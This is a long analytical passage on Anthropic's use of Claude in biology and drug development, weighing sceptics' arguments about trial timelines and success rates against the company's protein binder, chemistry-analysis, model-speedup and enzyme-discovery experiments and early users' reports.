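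Anthropic is unlikely to have taken up biology just to have something to show investors in 2026, because Amodei's essay, the first grants and the first product all came at least seven months before the confidential filing for the listing. The listing may still have influenced how fast the company moved and how heavily it publicised the results.

Anthropic may have been seeking revenue even though it started early, since a company can want new customers long before it sells shares. Kauderer-Abrams talked openly about investment and market share at the first launch. Many steps, such as getting Claude into the largest drug companies, would also make sense whether the company wanted to speed up medicine or make money.

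Anthropic's sense of mission also has some commercial value. Many employees joined because of its commitment to safety, and according to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that some might leave if they felt the company no longer lived up to its values. Work on neglected diseases could help keep these employees and improve the company's public image.

Public shareholders have less power to change these priorities than they would at most companies. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors. Investors who think Anthropic is spending too much on unprofitable science can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders.

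## The sceptics' case: experiments and trials set the pace

At Anthropic's launch event for Claude Science, Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive on Anthropic's board, explained what AI probably can't speed up. According to MedCity News, he divided the roughly twelve years between a finished drug candidate and approval into three kinds of delay:

- **Information delay** is the time it takes scientists to get hold of the facts they need. Narasimhan thinks tools like Claude Science can bring this down "almost to zero".
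- **Operational delay** is the time a large organisation takes to arrange experiments and trials. He expects AI to reduce it significantly.
- **Biological delay** is the time the experiments themselves take, in cells, animals or people. He put this at about 60% of the total and said the industry was "stuck with" it.

Narasimhan is hopeful overall and called the possible effect on public health "massive". But his figures are useful to sceptics because a director of Anthropic has little reason to understate what Claude can do.

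### How much time software could save

Sixty per cent of 12 years is 7.2 years, which leaves 4.8 years for the other two kinds of delay. If AI made all the non-biological work *s* times as fast, development would take

12 × (0.6 + 0.4/*s*) years

Doubling the speed of that work gives 9.6 years, and a tenfold speed-up gives 7.7. The answer never falls below 7.2, however large *s* becomes. This fits Narasimhan's estimate of seven or eight years, but the estimate is optimistic because AI would have to remove five-sixths of all the delay outside the experiments to reach eight.

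Anthropic's aim of a tenfold speed-up also covers discovery, which comes before Narasimhan's twelve years. If discovery takes four and a half years, as *DrugGym* suggests, the total is 16.5 years. Instant discovery and perfect organisation would cut that to 7.2 years, a 2.3-fold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up would require all the experiments and trials to fit into about 20 months.

The same limit applies in the laboratory. Specialised AI models have cut the time needed to design a new protein binder from months to days or weeks. But testing the designs in a wet lab still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Frank von Delft, who studies protein structures at the University of Oxford, told The Verge in July 2026 that AI models "haven't yet come close to making experiments unnecessary". Researchers still have to find out whether a candidate works, whether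 it is toxic and whether it can survive storage.

Jared Auclair, who works on cell and gene therapies at Northeastern University, is much more hopeful, saying in Northeastern Global News' *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help* (2026) that AI in the right hands could cut development from 10–15 years to 2–5. If Narasimhan's 60% is right, experiments alone take 6–9 years of the current timeline, so AI would have to shorten them too. Auclair also worries that a general-purpose model can invent facts or miss details in regulatory guidance, and he calls Claude Science "a co-pilot that requires a skilled pilot".

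### Why the 60% varies

Narasimhan's 60% is a round figure from a talk, and the real share must differ between diseases. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has moved quickly. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it in 2020, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is about seven years, the time Narasimhan hopes the average drug will take with AI, and most of the work came before today's models existed. Development was quicker partly because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

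It is also unclear whether Narasimhan counts the time spent finding patients in the 60%. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists the first dose in January 2026, full enrolment in the first half of 2028 and the main results in late 2028 or early 2029. On that schedule, enrolment takes at least two of roughly three years. If the 60% includes this time, software that found suitable patients sooner could shorten development to less than 7.2 years.

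### Better drugs and faster trials

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei repeated his forecast of one-year trials for better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objects that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to test it.

Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in older women. Researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause. About 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. A Phase 3 trial has to continue until enough patients have broken a bone, which usually means following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

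The example is good evidence that a drug likely to succeed can still need a long trial, but it is weaker against Amodei's argument that trials are long because most drugs barely work. Suppose 2% of patients on the usual treatment break a bone each year. By the standard formula, a one-year trial would need about 14,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that prevents 30% of those fractures. If the drug prevented 90% of them, about 1,000 people would be enough. A very effective drug could therefore have a much smaller trial, although one year would reveal little about side effects that take longer to appear. AI would also have to find drugs far better than today's, which is harder than finding ones that pass trials.

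Teslo argues that improving AI's predictions depends on trials too. Most models for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which is an imperfect guide to how drugs work in people. They also need data from small early trials in humans, so they can't improve faster than those trials produce results.

She expects AI to help somewhat with choosing trial sites, matching patients to trials and drafting documents, but thinks large gains need changes in regulation. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. People in the industry told her informally that this is about twice as fast as in the United States. She also wants regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that predict a later benefit. Getting bone density qualified as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials, for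 example, took 12 years, mostly because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process.

Slow trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept surrogate endpoints for blood cancers much more often. If AI produced many good candidates and trials stayed slow, companies would probably favour diseases where trials give quick results over ageing or osteoporosis.

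### Doubling the success rate

Narasimhan hopes the success rate will double from 8% to 16%, which would cut the number of candidates needed for each approved drug from about 12.5 to about six. Better safety predictions and better-designed molecules could both contribute, The Decoder reports, although the effect of choosing patients more carefully is unclear.

Doubling the success rate would probably matter more than shortening the timeline. It would produce twice as many drugs each year from the same number of candidates. Cutting development by four or five years would make each drug available sooner, but wouldn't by itself increase the number approved each year afterwards. Even a doubling would be far short of the tenfold gain in Amodei's "compressed 21st century".

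In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) writes that early Phase 1 results are better for AI-designed drugs than for ordinary drugs, but that the advantage may not last into later trials. On Sertkaya and Berger's figures, the overall success rate would rise from 8.5% to only 14% if every candidate passed Phase 1. Doubling the overall rate through Phase 2 alone would mean raising that phase's pass rate from 36% to 72%, which would probably require choosing better targets.

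### Why faster analysis doesn't find the right target

Suppose Claude finds in an hour, instead of a month, that a gene is unusually active in scarred lungs. A drug that blocks the gene's protein should help patients if the gene drives the scarring, but it could be useless or harmful if the body has switched the gene on to repair the damage. The measurements look the same either way, so analysing them faster doesn't show which explanation is right.

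To find out, researchers have to change the gene's activity and see what happens. They can do this in cells and mice within months, but the result may not hold in people. A company can therefore design an excellent molecule, run a well-organised trial and still learn years later that the target was wrong. Narasimhan said AI had left this problem largely unsolved, MedCity News reports.

Matthew Todd of University College London and Namshik Han of the University of Cambridge told The Verge that there is too little good public data on, for example, how chemicals behave in the body. Even well-studied areas of biology still have large gaps. Anthropic has the same difficulty when it trains Claude. Kauderer-Abrams said that biology often has "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on, according to SynBioBeta. Even when experts agree on an answer, a model that learns from them will also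 learn any mistake they share.

Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the AI drug company Xaira Therapeutics, instead attributes two-thirds of failures to companies being unable to identify the right patients for a drug that works. If a drug improves a symptom score by ten points in one patient in five and does nothing for the rest, the average improvement is two points. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting that two-point average would take about 25 times as many people as detecting the ten-point improvement in those who respond.

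If he is right, some failed drugs could succeed with a better choice of patients. But he has a stake in this view, because Xaira is building AI models partly to improve patient selection. Narasimhan is less sure how much it would help.

Xaira's method does address the problem of cause and effect. Its scientists switch off single genes in cells and organoids (miniature lab-grown organs), or add chemicals, and measure the response. A model trained on the results can predict what happens when several genes change at once, or in a type of cell it hasn't seen. AI might well get better at choosing targets this way, but Xaira has to run a great many experiments first. Tessier-Lavigne doesn't expect to be "pushing a button anytime soon" to get a drug candidate.

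### The case for more attempts

Most of the people urging caution also expect AI to help. Chris Boerner, chief executive of Bristol Myers Squibb, which already uses Claude, said at the June launch that "we don't want to get over our skis", and gave talk of "curing cancer in our lifetime" as an example. Todd thinks an AI-designed drug is "a long way off" approval, but told The Verge that AI is immensely useful for trying out new ideas.

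Cheaper early research would let companies try more of those ideas. By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, non-clinical work is 40% of the full cost of a new drug. If that work became free and instant, the same budget would pay for about two-thirds more drugs. The real gain would be smaller because companies would still have to pay for laboratory and animal tests.

The benefit could be largest for diseases that few companies study. Michael Pollastri, a Northeastern University scientist who looks for new uses for existing drugs, mainly against tropical diseases, told Northeastern Global News that automating the search for information could speed up his experiments "by orders of magnitude". He hadn't yet tried Claude Science and based this hope on how slow the present process is.

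AI could also lead to drugs that nobody could design before. Tessier-Lavigne said several companies can now produce tightly binding antibodies against a large share of the targets they try. He is most excited about targets that researchers had considered undruggable. Even if such a drug takes seven years to arrive, it would be a large improvement for patients who have no treatment.

Trials may also have more room for improvement than past results suggest. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, a researcher at the cancer company Noetik says that most machine learning in biology is aimed at the preclinical stage. AI may have done little to shorten trials partly because few people have worked on the problem.

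### AI-designed drugs in trials

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval by mid-November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At least three had reached Phase 3 or later.

| Drug and disease | Role of AI | Stage | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, about 320 patients | October 2029 |
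| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts in the body | Phase 3, two trials of 786 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. In a trial against deucravacitinib, an older pill, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*). But it is a weak test of whether AI can choose targets, because deucravacitinib, which Boerner's company launched in 2022, acts on the same protein. Nimbus also combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research, Peter Tummino, rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". The result is stronger evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target.

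Rentosertib is a better test because Insilico Medicine used generative AI to choose its target, a protein called TNIK. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to lung scarring before. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres after 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

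Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug didn't get past an early-stage trial, Bilodeau writes. "AI-designed" drugs are also hard to compare with ordinary ones because the term has no agreed definition. A company might use AI for one step or for nearly all of them.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Phase 2 results would be the most informative. If 20 drugs with AI-chosen targets entered Phase 2, about seven would pass at the usual rate, and that result would support the sceptics. If AI had doubled the rate, about 14 would pass, which would be hard to explain by luck. A single success in Phase 3, even rentosertib's, would be much weaker evidence because about two-thirds of ordinary drugs pass that stage.

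Shorter trials would be evidence against the sceptics' case if they tested the same diseases and measured the same outcomes as before. A fall in average trial length alone could just mean that companies had moved to diseases where trials produce results sooner. Trials got longer in 2025, according to the industry's figures.

Drug programmes for rare diseases may provide an answer sooner. Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew in late 2025 that development can be shorter for some of these diseases because the balance of risk and benefit is different. In the same interview, he said it was "too early to call it" on whether AI was speeding up drug discovery as people had hoped.

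## What Anthropic's own experiments show

From August to October 2026, Anthropic published results from its own experiments using Claude to design proteins, read chemical data, speed up biology software and search DNA for new enzymes. These experiments only test work done long before a drug trial. They do give earlier evidence than the AI-designed drugs now in Phase 3 trials, which aren't due to produce their main results before late 2028. Anthropic chose all the tasks itself, and for some it used models that most scientists couldn't get.

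### How Claude designed the binders

In the largest experiment, published on 18 August, Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes the method in detail and lists Claude Science as the first author.

Claude received the name of each target and a few facts about it, a collection of papers, and about 16,000 words of instructions. Nobody told it which part of the target to aim for, and it had to install the design programs itself. For each target, Claude then:

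1. read about the target and chose a patch of its surface to attach to;
2. used specialised models such as RFdiffusion3 to generate backbones, which are the three-dimensional shapes of possible proteins;
3. used another model, usually SolubleMPNN, to choose a chain of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that should fold into each shape;
4. removed duplicates and anything that resembled a known protein;
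5. ran structure prediction models to see how each design would sit against the target, and scored the designs by the models' confidence;
6. altered the best designs and scored them again, if it expected this to help;
7. ranked the 30 it considered most promising.

During the runs, people approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions, but they made no scientific decisions. Anthropic ordered the 30 proteins exactly as Claude had designed them.

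Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview each worked on 14 targets at once for 48 hours, with $50,000 to spend on rented processors. Mythos Preview also worked on 16 targets separately, with 24 hours and $10,000 for each, and Opus 4.8 did the same for three targets. Each $10,000 budget pays for about 2,500 hours on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful AI chip. If Claude spent its full allowance every time, the processors cost $290,000. This doesn't include the cost of running Claude or of testing the proteins, which Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, puts at probably more than $100,000.

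### How two laboratories measured binding

Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made and tested the proteins. According to Shanehsazzadeh, neither knew which model had designed a protein or how Claude had ranked it, and neither saw the other's results.

Both relied mainly on surface plasmon resonance, a method in which a thin metal film reflects light differently as molecules collect on it. The laboratory fixes a design to the film and washes the target over it. If the two bind, the signal rises. When the laboratory switches to plain liquid, the signal falls as the target comes loose. The speed of the rise and fall gives the dissociation constant, *K*<sub>D</sub>:

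*K*<sub>D</sub> = *k*<sub>off</sub> / *k*<sub>on</sub>

Here *k*<sub>on</sub> describes how fast the molecules attach and *k*<sub>off</sub> how fast they separate, so a lower *K*<sub>D</sub> means tighter binding. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), a drug with a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 10 nM will occupy half of its targets, while one with a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 1,000 nM will occupy only about 1%. Anthropic called a binder high-affinity if its *K*<sub>D</sub> was below 10 nM, and 90 of Claude's designs met that standard.

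The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Anthropic combined their results using a rule it wrote after the data arrived. This could have let it choose a rule that favoured its results, but the effect was small, raising the count of binders from 336 using Adaptyv's results alone to 354. Anthropic also left out one of the 16 targets because the protein clumped and gave unreadable results at both laboratories.

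### Hit rates

The 354 binders came from 1,320 designs, a hit rate of 26.8%. Most came from three sets of runs:

| Model and set-up | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. That is good news for ordinary laboratories, because Opus 4.8 was generally available while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview did clearly better when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times as much computing for each target, which may explain the improvement.

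Results varied much more between targets than between models. Of 90 designs against TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 bound. Only three of 90 bound BBF-14, an artificial protein unlike any in nature, and none of 90 bound maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives binders little to hold on to.

These failures were almost impossible to predict from Claude's scores. Designs against the hardest targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound. Only the laboratory tests showed which targets Claude had failed on, which supports the sceptics' point that experiments remain necessary even for a task that AI does well.

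The scores were more useful for choosing between designs for the same target. About half of the designs that Claude ranked first bound their target. A laboratory that tested only the top five designs from a run would have found a binder about two-thirds of the time.

The most surprising success was against TNF-alpha, a protein that triggers inflammation. Drugs such as Humira block it, but several expert groups had failed to design a binder for it from scratch. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs worked, all from Opus 4.8, the less capable model. However, the twelve are variations on only four backbones, and eight share the same one. Anthropic ran each combination of model, set-up and target only once, so Opus may have found a working backbone by chance. Counting each backbone only once lowers the hit rate for the whole experiment slightly, to 24.7%.

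### The comparison with human designers

Anthropic announced that Claude could design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". Shanehsazzadeh is more careful and doesn't claim that Claude would beat an expert with the same tools and budget, because Anthropic didn't test that. The human results come from six open competitions and hackathons that Adaptyv had already held.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition designs that bound |
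|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| GDF-8 (latent form) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude's lead on the first four targets is too large to be luck, but its lead on the last two could easily be. Adaptyv wrote that Claude had surpassed the hit rates of all Adaptyv's competitions and pointed to a more than threefold lead on 15-PGDH, though that lead compares just one binder from Claude with one from the competition.

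Claude's best binders also bound at least as tightly as the best competition entries on five of the six targets. The comparison is most reliable for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, because Adaptyv remeasured the competition's winner alongside Claude's designs. The winner had a *K*<sub>D</sub> of 45 nM, compared with 3.9 nM for Claude's best design.

Claude had an unfair advantage in four of the six competitions, because its reading material included their results. Anthropic included GDF-8 and 15-PGDH because Claude had no such help with them. Mythos Preview did well on GDF-8, with 14 binders out of 30, although Adaptyv had no known binder to use as a control. Opus 4.8 got none out of 30.

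There is little sign that Claude copied its designs. Shanehsazzadeh compared them with every protein in the main public database of structures and found no close match for 98% of the designs.

Anthropic's other comparison, with a typical hit rate of 10 to 15%, is less informative. That rate comes from a public collection of designs against many targets, and an average hit rate can depend heavily on which targets are chosen. Claude's own hit rate ranged from zero to 80% depending on the target.

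### Why Claude did well

Claude used the same programs as other protein designers, which puzzled the computational biologist Claus Wilke. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026), he considered whether Claude had more computing power, newer programs, help from earlier work on the same targets, or luck. He ruled out computing power because he thought leading groups used about as much.

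Two days later, Wilke's *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026) credited newer programs, mostly ESMFold2, a structure prediction model that the research organisation Biohub had released only months earlier. Wilke had watched a video by Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer, who pointed out that Anthropic had instructed Claude to score its designs with ESMFold2. Frenz also thought Claude had wasted a lot of computing power.

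Anthropic's own tests partly support this explanation. Before the experiment, Anthropic used Claude Science to compare scoring models on 3,532 older designs whose binding was already known. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, AlphaFold3 got 0.55, a fast version of ESMFold2 got 0.62, and the combination Claude later used got about 0.65. Many competition entrants had to work without ESMFold2, so comparing Claude with them partly compares new software with old.

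The instructions also took a lot of expertise to write, although people gave Claude very little help during the experiment. Wilke compared the amount of material to a PhD thesis. About a third of it concerns protein design. The rest covers how to manage a long job, including how to pace spending, divide work among agents and check results. Anthropic kept revising those parts in trial runs until Claude could reliably work for one or two days.

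The result is still important because one set of instructions, with small changes, worked for nearly all the targets, and Anthropic has published those instructions along with the data. Horsman thinks the real advance is that someone who isn't a protein designer can now run all these programs by describing a goal in plain language. Another automated workflow can do this too. Adaptyv had earlier tested ten of its TREM2 designs, and nine bound. In Claude's three TREM2 runs, ten, nine and ten of the top ten designs bound.

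Horsman also wrote that Claude hadn't suddenly learned the physics of proteins, though more recent models do seem to have more knowledge of proteins. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave several AI models the start of a little-studied bacterial protein and tested whether they could predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 did this better than any of the open protein models Tu ran, while general models from other companies couldn't do it at all. Claude could do it even for proteins that became public after Anthropic had finished collecting training data. Predicting a natural sequence is easier than inventing a binder, but future versions of Claude may depend less on specialised programs.

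### Later binder tests

Anthropic has repeated the test with stronger models. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 reached a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets in September. (News reports that describe 12 molecules confuse the targets with the designs.) This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 35%, because the number of targets changed and August's results showed that the choice of targets greatly affects the hit rate.

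On three targets, Mythos 5.1's best designs bound ten times as tightly as the best competition entries. The Nipah virus comparison excludes a competition design that binds a different part of the protein about as tightly as Claude's best. Even so, these results are stronger than August's, when Claude's Nipah binders were weaker than the winning ones.

In October an unreleased research model designed binders against scorpion neurotoxins, and Adaptyv and Twist tested 211 of them. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes a prompt and four follow-up messages that Anthropic wrote with Citrini Research, a financial research firm. Claude therefore had more guidance during the work than in August, when nobody sent it scientific advice after the start.

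### How far a binder is from a drug

Adaptyv describes the August proteins as "not real therapeutics" because they have completed only the first step. A developer would still have to make a binder stable and manufacturable, then show in preclinical tests that it does something useful. Anthropic acknowledges that small binders like these aren't a standard type of drug.

Nobody tested whether Claude's binders have any biological effect, or determined their actual structures. Where Claude aimed them is encouraging, though. A binder can block a protein by covering the site where its natural partner attaches, and on eight of the ten targets where that site is known, Claude aimed at least 91% of its designs there.

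Preclinical studies also need a molecule that works in animals. Shanehsazzadeh reports testing 233 binders against the mouse version of their target, and 130 attached to it. The success rate ranged from 68 of 69 for TREM2 to two of 36 for PD-L1, a target of many cancer drugs. A company with a PD-L1 binder might therefore need to do more design work before testing in mice.

The time saved is small compared with all of drug development. If Claude cuts two months of design work to two days, it shortens discovery, which can take four and a half years, by about 4%. The benefit could be much larger if researchers used the time to try many more targets, but they would then also need more laboratory tests.

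Those tests could also improve Claude's designs. In August, Claude designed everything before it saw any results. Adaptyv wants agents to receive the measurements, learn from the failures and design a second batch. Each round would take a couple of weeks in the laboratory, however quickly Claude worked.

### Reading a chemist's raw data

The August announcement included a much smaller experiment in analytical chemistry. Chemists who make a compound have to confirm it is the one they wanted and measure its purity. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5, a generally available model, could do this analysis.

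Chemists often use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to check a sample's identity. They put the sample in a strong magnetic field and send a radio pulse through it, and its hydrogen atoms give off a faint signal. The signal mixes many frequencies, which a calculation called a Fourier transform separates into peaks. A peak's position indicates what the hydrogen atoms are attached to, and the area under it shows how many there are.

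They check purity with liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS). A column separates the sample's components, a detector measures how much ultraviolet light each one absorbs, and a second instrument measures each one's mass. Purity is the main component's share of the total ultraviolet light absorbed, so it doesn't account for impurities that absorb none.

Anthropic gave Claude the raw files for one routine sample from a contract laboratory, with a short request and none of the software that normally opens such files. Claude finished the NMR analysis in 23 minutes and the LC-MS analysis in 19. It measured a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Claude's hydrogen count for each NMR peak was within 0.08 of the laboratory's.

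Claude also noticed four broad peaks among the 18 and thought they came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It suggested adding heavy water to the sample, a sensible next step because this would replace such atoms and make their peaks shrink or disappear. The laboratory had already done this. When Claude received the new file, it first reported that all four peaks had gone, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

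The LC-MS file was harder to open because the manufacturer doesn't publish the format. Claude worked out how the file stored its data, then recalculated the total signal for each of 2,664 scans and compared it with the total the instrument had recorded. All of the totals matched, which would be very unlikely if Claude had misread the file.

The accuracy was excellent, but one clean sample can't show how often Claude makes mistakes. A chemist would want Claude's results on hundreds of samples, including messy mixtures and some where the reaction had produced the wrong compound. Anthropic had been studying Claude's use of NMR since at least June, when its *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) described an examination by David Kamber, one of the company's chemists.

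The time Claude saved is also hard to measure. Anthropic puts the usual analysis at half an hour to an hour per sample. The contract laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for each NMR spectrum, compared with Claude's 23 minutes. But the laboratory's finished report took four days, partly because samples wait while chemists do other things. Claude's main advantage is that it can start at once and work on many samples at the same time, which would reduce what Narasimhan calls operational delay.

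### Faster biology models

Few laboratories can spend $10,000 on processors for every target, so Anthropic had Claude rewrite the biology models to run more efficiently. Mythos 5.1 started with seven models and made them 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. It wrote new code for the processors and stored intermediate results so the models didn't have to recalculate them. For large jobs, such as testing every possible mutation near every human gene, this cut the estimated processor costs by 30 to 60%.

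An unreleased research model then did the same for more than 30 models in just under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. If everything Claude ran in the August experiment sped up that much, the cost per target would fall from $10,000 to about $2,500. The actual saving would depend on which models a laboratory used.

Anthropic reports that the faster versions of the first seven models gave outputs identical to those of the originals, which is the strictest check that the speedup did not change the results. Because the new code is public, a laboratory can repeat the check by running both versions on the same protein. This is much easier than checking the protein designs, which outsiders would have to make and test.

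Claude also created a low-memory mode for predicting the structures of very large groups of molecules, or complexes. Many structure prediction models divide a complex into tokens, each of which is an amino acid, a building block of DNA or RNA, or an atom in a small molecule. The models store information about every pair of tokens, and a complex of 10,000 tokens has 100 million pairs. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs, so large complexes soon exhaust the available memory. According to Anthropic, the new mode can accurately predict the structures of complexes of more than 10,000 tokens on a single server with NVIDIA processors.

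The public design competition that Anthropic and Adaptyv announced on the same day could produce some of the most useful data. Before the August experiment, the two largest public collections of binder designs together contained about 5,700, so testing more than 5,000 new ones could nearly double the data available. The competition might also show how much Claude adds, if the organisers record who used it and compare those entries with designs that experts made using the same new software.

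### Anthropic's biology laboratory

Anthropic relied on outside laboratories for the August tests, but it was already building its own research group. The group formed in spring 2026 to find out whether general AI models could speed up basic discoveries in biology. Anthropic decided that this required its own wet lab and a single team to both train Claude in biology and run experiments.

Reuters first reported on 18 September that Anthropic had set up a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Deutscher covered the story the same day. Anthropic formally introduced it on 23 September in a post that included the laboratory's first results, so the laboratory must have been working for some time before either date.

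A spokesperson told Reuters that the laboratory was "not for drug discovery specifically", although Anthropic was already developing its own drugs. Claude would direct robots to do some of the work there, and outside partners would do some of the rest.

Anthropic's case for basic research is that many important tools in biology came from someone noticing something odd in nature. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences and made genetic engineering possible, came from bacterial defences against viruses. PCR, the method of copying DNA behind many medical tests, was based on an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. Databases now contain far more DNA sequences than people can examine closely, so it makes sense to have agents look through them. But these examples are famous successes, and most oddities probably never lead to a useful tool.

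### The new enzyme system

The laboratory's first published search was for unusual systems built around a reverse transcriptase. This enzyme copies RNA into DNA (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, 2026), whereas cells normally copy DNA into RNA.

Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one agent spotted a pattern of repeated DNA "by eye", which apparently means it noticed the repeats just by reading the sequence.

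The repeats led Anthropic to a system it calls ART, which comes from bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory tests that followed, but the company says they otherwise gave only high-level direction. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considers the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone, but adds that ART may turn out to have no use.

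Anthropic compares ART to CRISPR because of the repeats. In bacteria, CRISPR repeats separate short pieces of DNA taken from viruses that attacked in the past. The bacterium makes RNA copies of these pieces, which guide a protein to cut the same virus's DNA if it returns. Scientists turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides. ART's repeats look similar, but that doesn't show that ART stores pieces of DNA, cuts anything or follows a guide.

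Anthropic doesn't know what ART does for the virus. It might help the virus overcome a bacterium's defences or compete with other viruses, or it might do something else. To find out, biologists could remove ART from a virus and see whether the virus still infects bacteria as well. They would also need to learn which RNA the enzyme copies. Until they have done such experiments, it is much too early to claim, as in Kanchwala's headline, that ART could "rewrite the future of gene editing". ART is probably the "molecular machine" in the founders' letter to investors.

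The discovery partly tests Amodei's argument that more intelligence would speed up biology. In his example of CRISPR, the slow part came after biologists had noticed the repeats, and Claude has so far done only the equivalent of noticing them. If Claude also helped scientists work out what ART does within a year or two, that would be much stronger evidence for his view.

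## What drug companies and academic laboratories report

Scientists at drug companies and universities have tried Claude on their own problems, from reviewing the literature to checking factory records. Their evidence covers a wider range of work than Anthropic's own experiments, which used tasks that Anthropic picked, but it is less rigorous. Most of the figures are the users' own estimates, and Anthropic, which wants to sell the product, released many of them.

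### Three early users of Claude Science

When Anthropic released Claude Science in June 2026, it described three users who had already worked with it.

Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, built a system of about 20 skills for writing review articles, which are long surveys of the research on a subject. Agents read thousands of papers and store each paper's central claim and main numerical finding in a database. Other agents then plan the argument, write the review section by section and draw charts that compare results across studies. Each writing agent works with a critic agent that checks the draft's accuracy and citations.

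Lecoq's team used to take up to two years to produce one review. He now has about ten, many of them more than 100 pages long, but their quality is harder to judge. Agents checked the citations, and the team was still working with experts to improve the critics. To check all of the roughly 1,000 pages properly, an expert would have to go back to many of the original papers. Lecoq is also not fully independent, because his institute has been developing agents with Anthropic since February, as Fortune reported.

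Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, studies why some people are more likely to develop glioma, a type of brain tumour. Thousands of inherited differences in DNA each change the risk slightly, and his group analyses how they add up. Francis said Claude Science does these analyses in about a tenth of the time.

This is better evidence than Lecoq's, because the work began before Claude Science existed and the group checked Claude's results separately. But the same people did the work and checked it. If they had to repeat an analysis the old way to check it, they saved no time on that analysis and benefited only once they trusted the method. The study also suits Claude unusually well, because the data already exist and only computation remains.

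The third user, Manifold Bio, makes medicines that home in on one organ or cell type and spare the rest of the body. It can test millions of binders against hundreds of targets at once in a living body. Claude Science chose the target proteins for Manifold's latest experiments. It assessed whether each protein sits on the surface of the right cells, how the cells move it around and whether targeting it would be safe, then ranked the candidates by criteria Manifold had derived from its own data.

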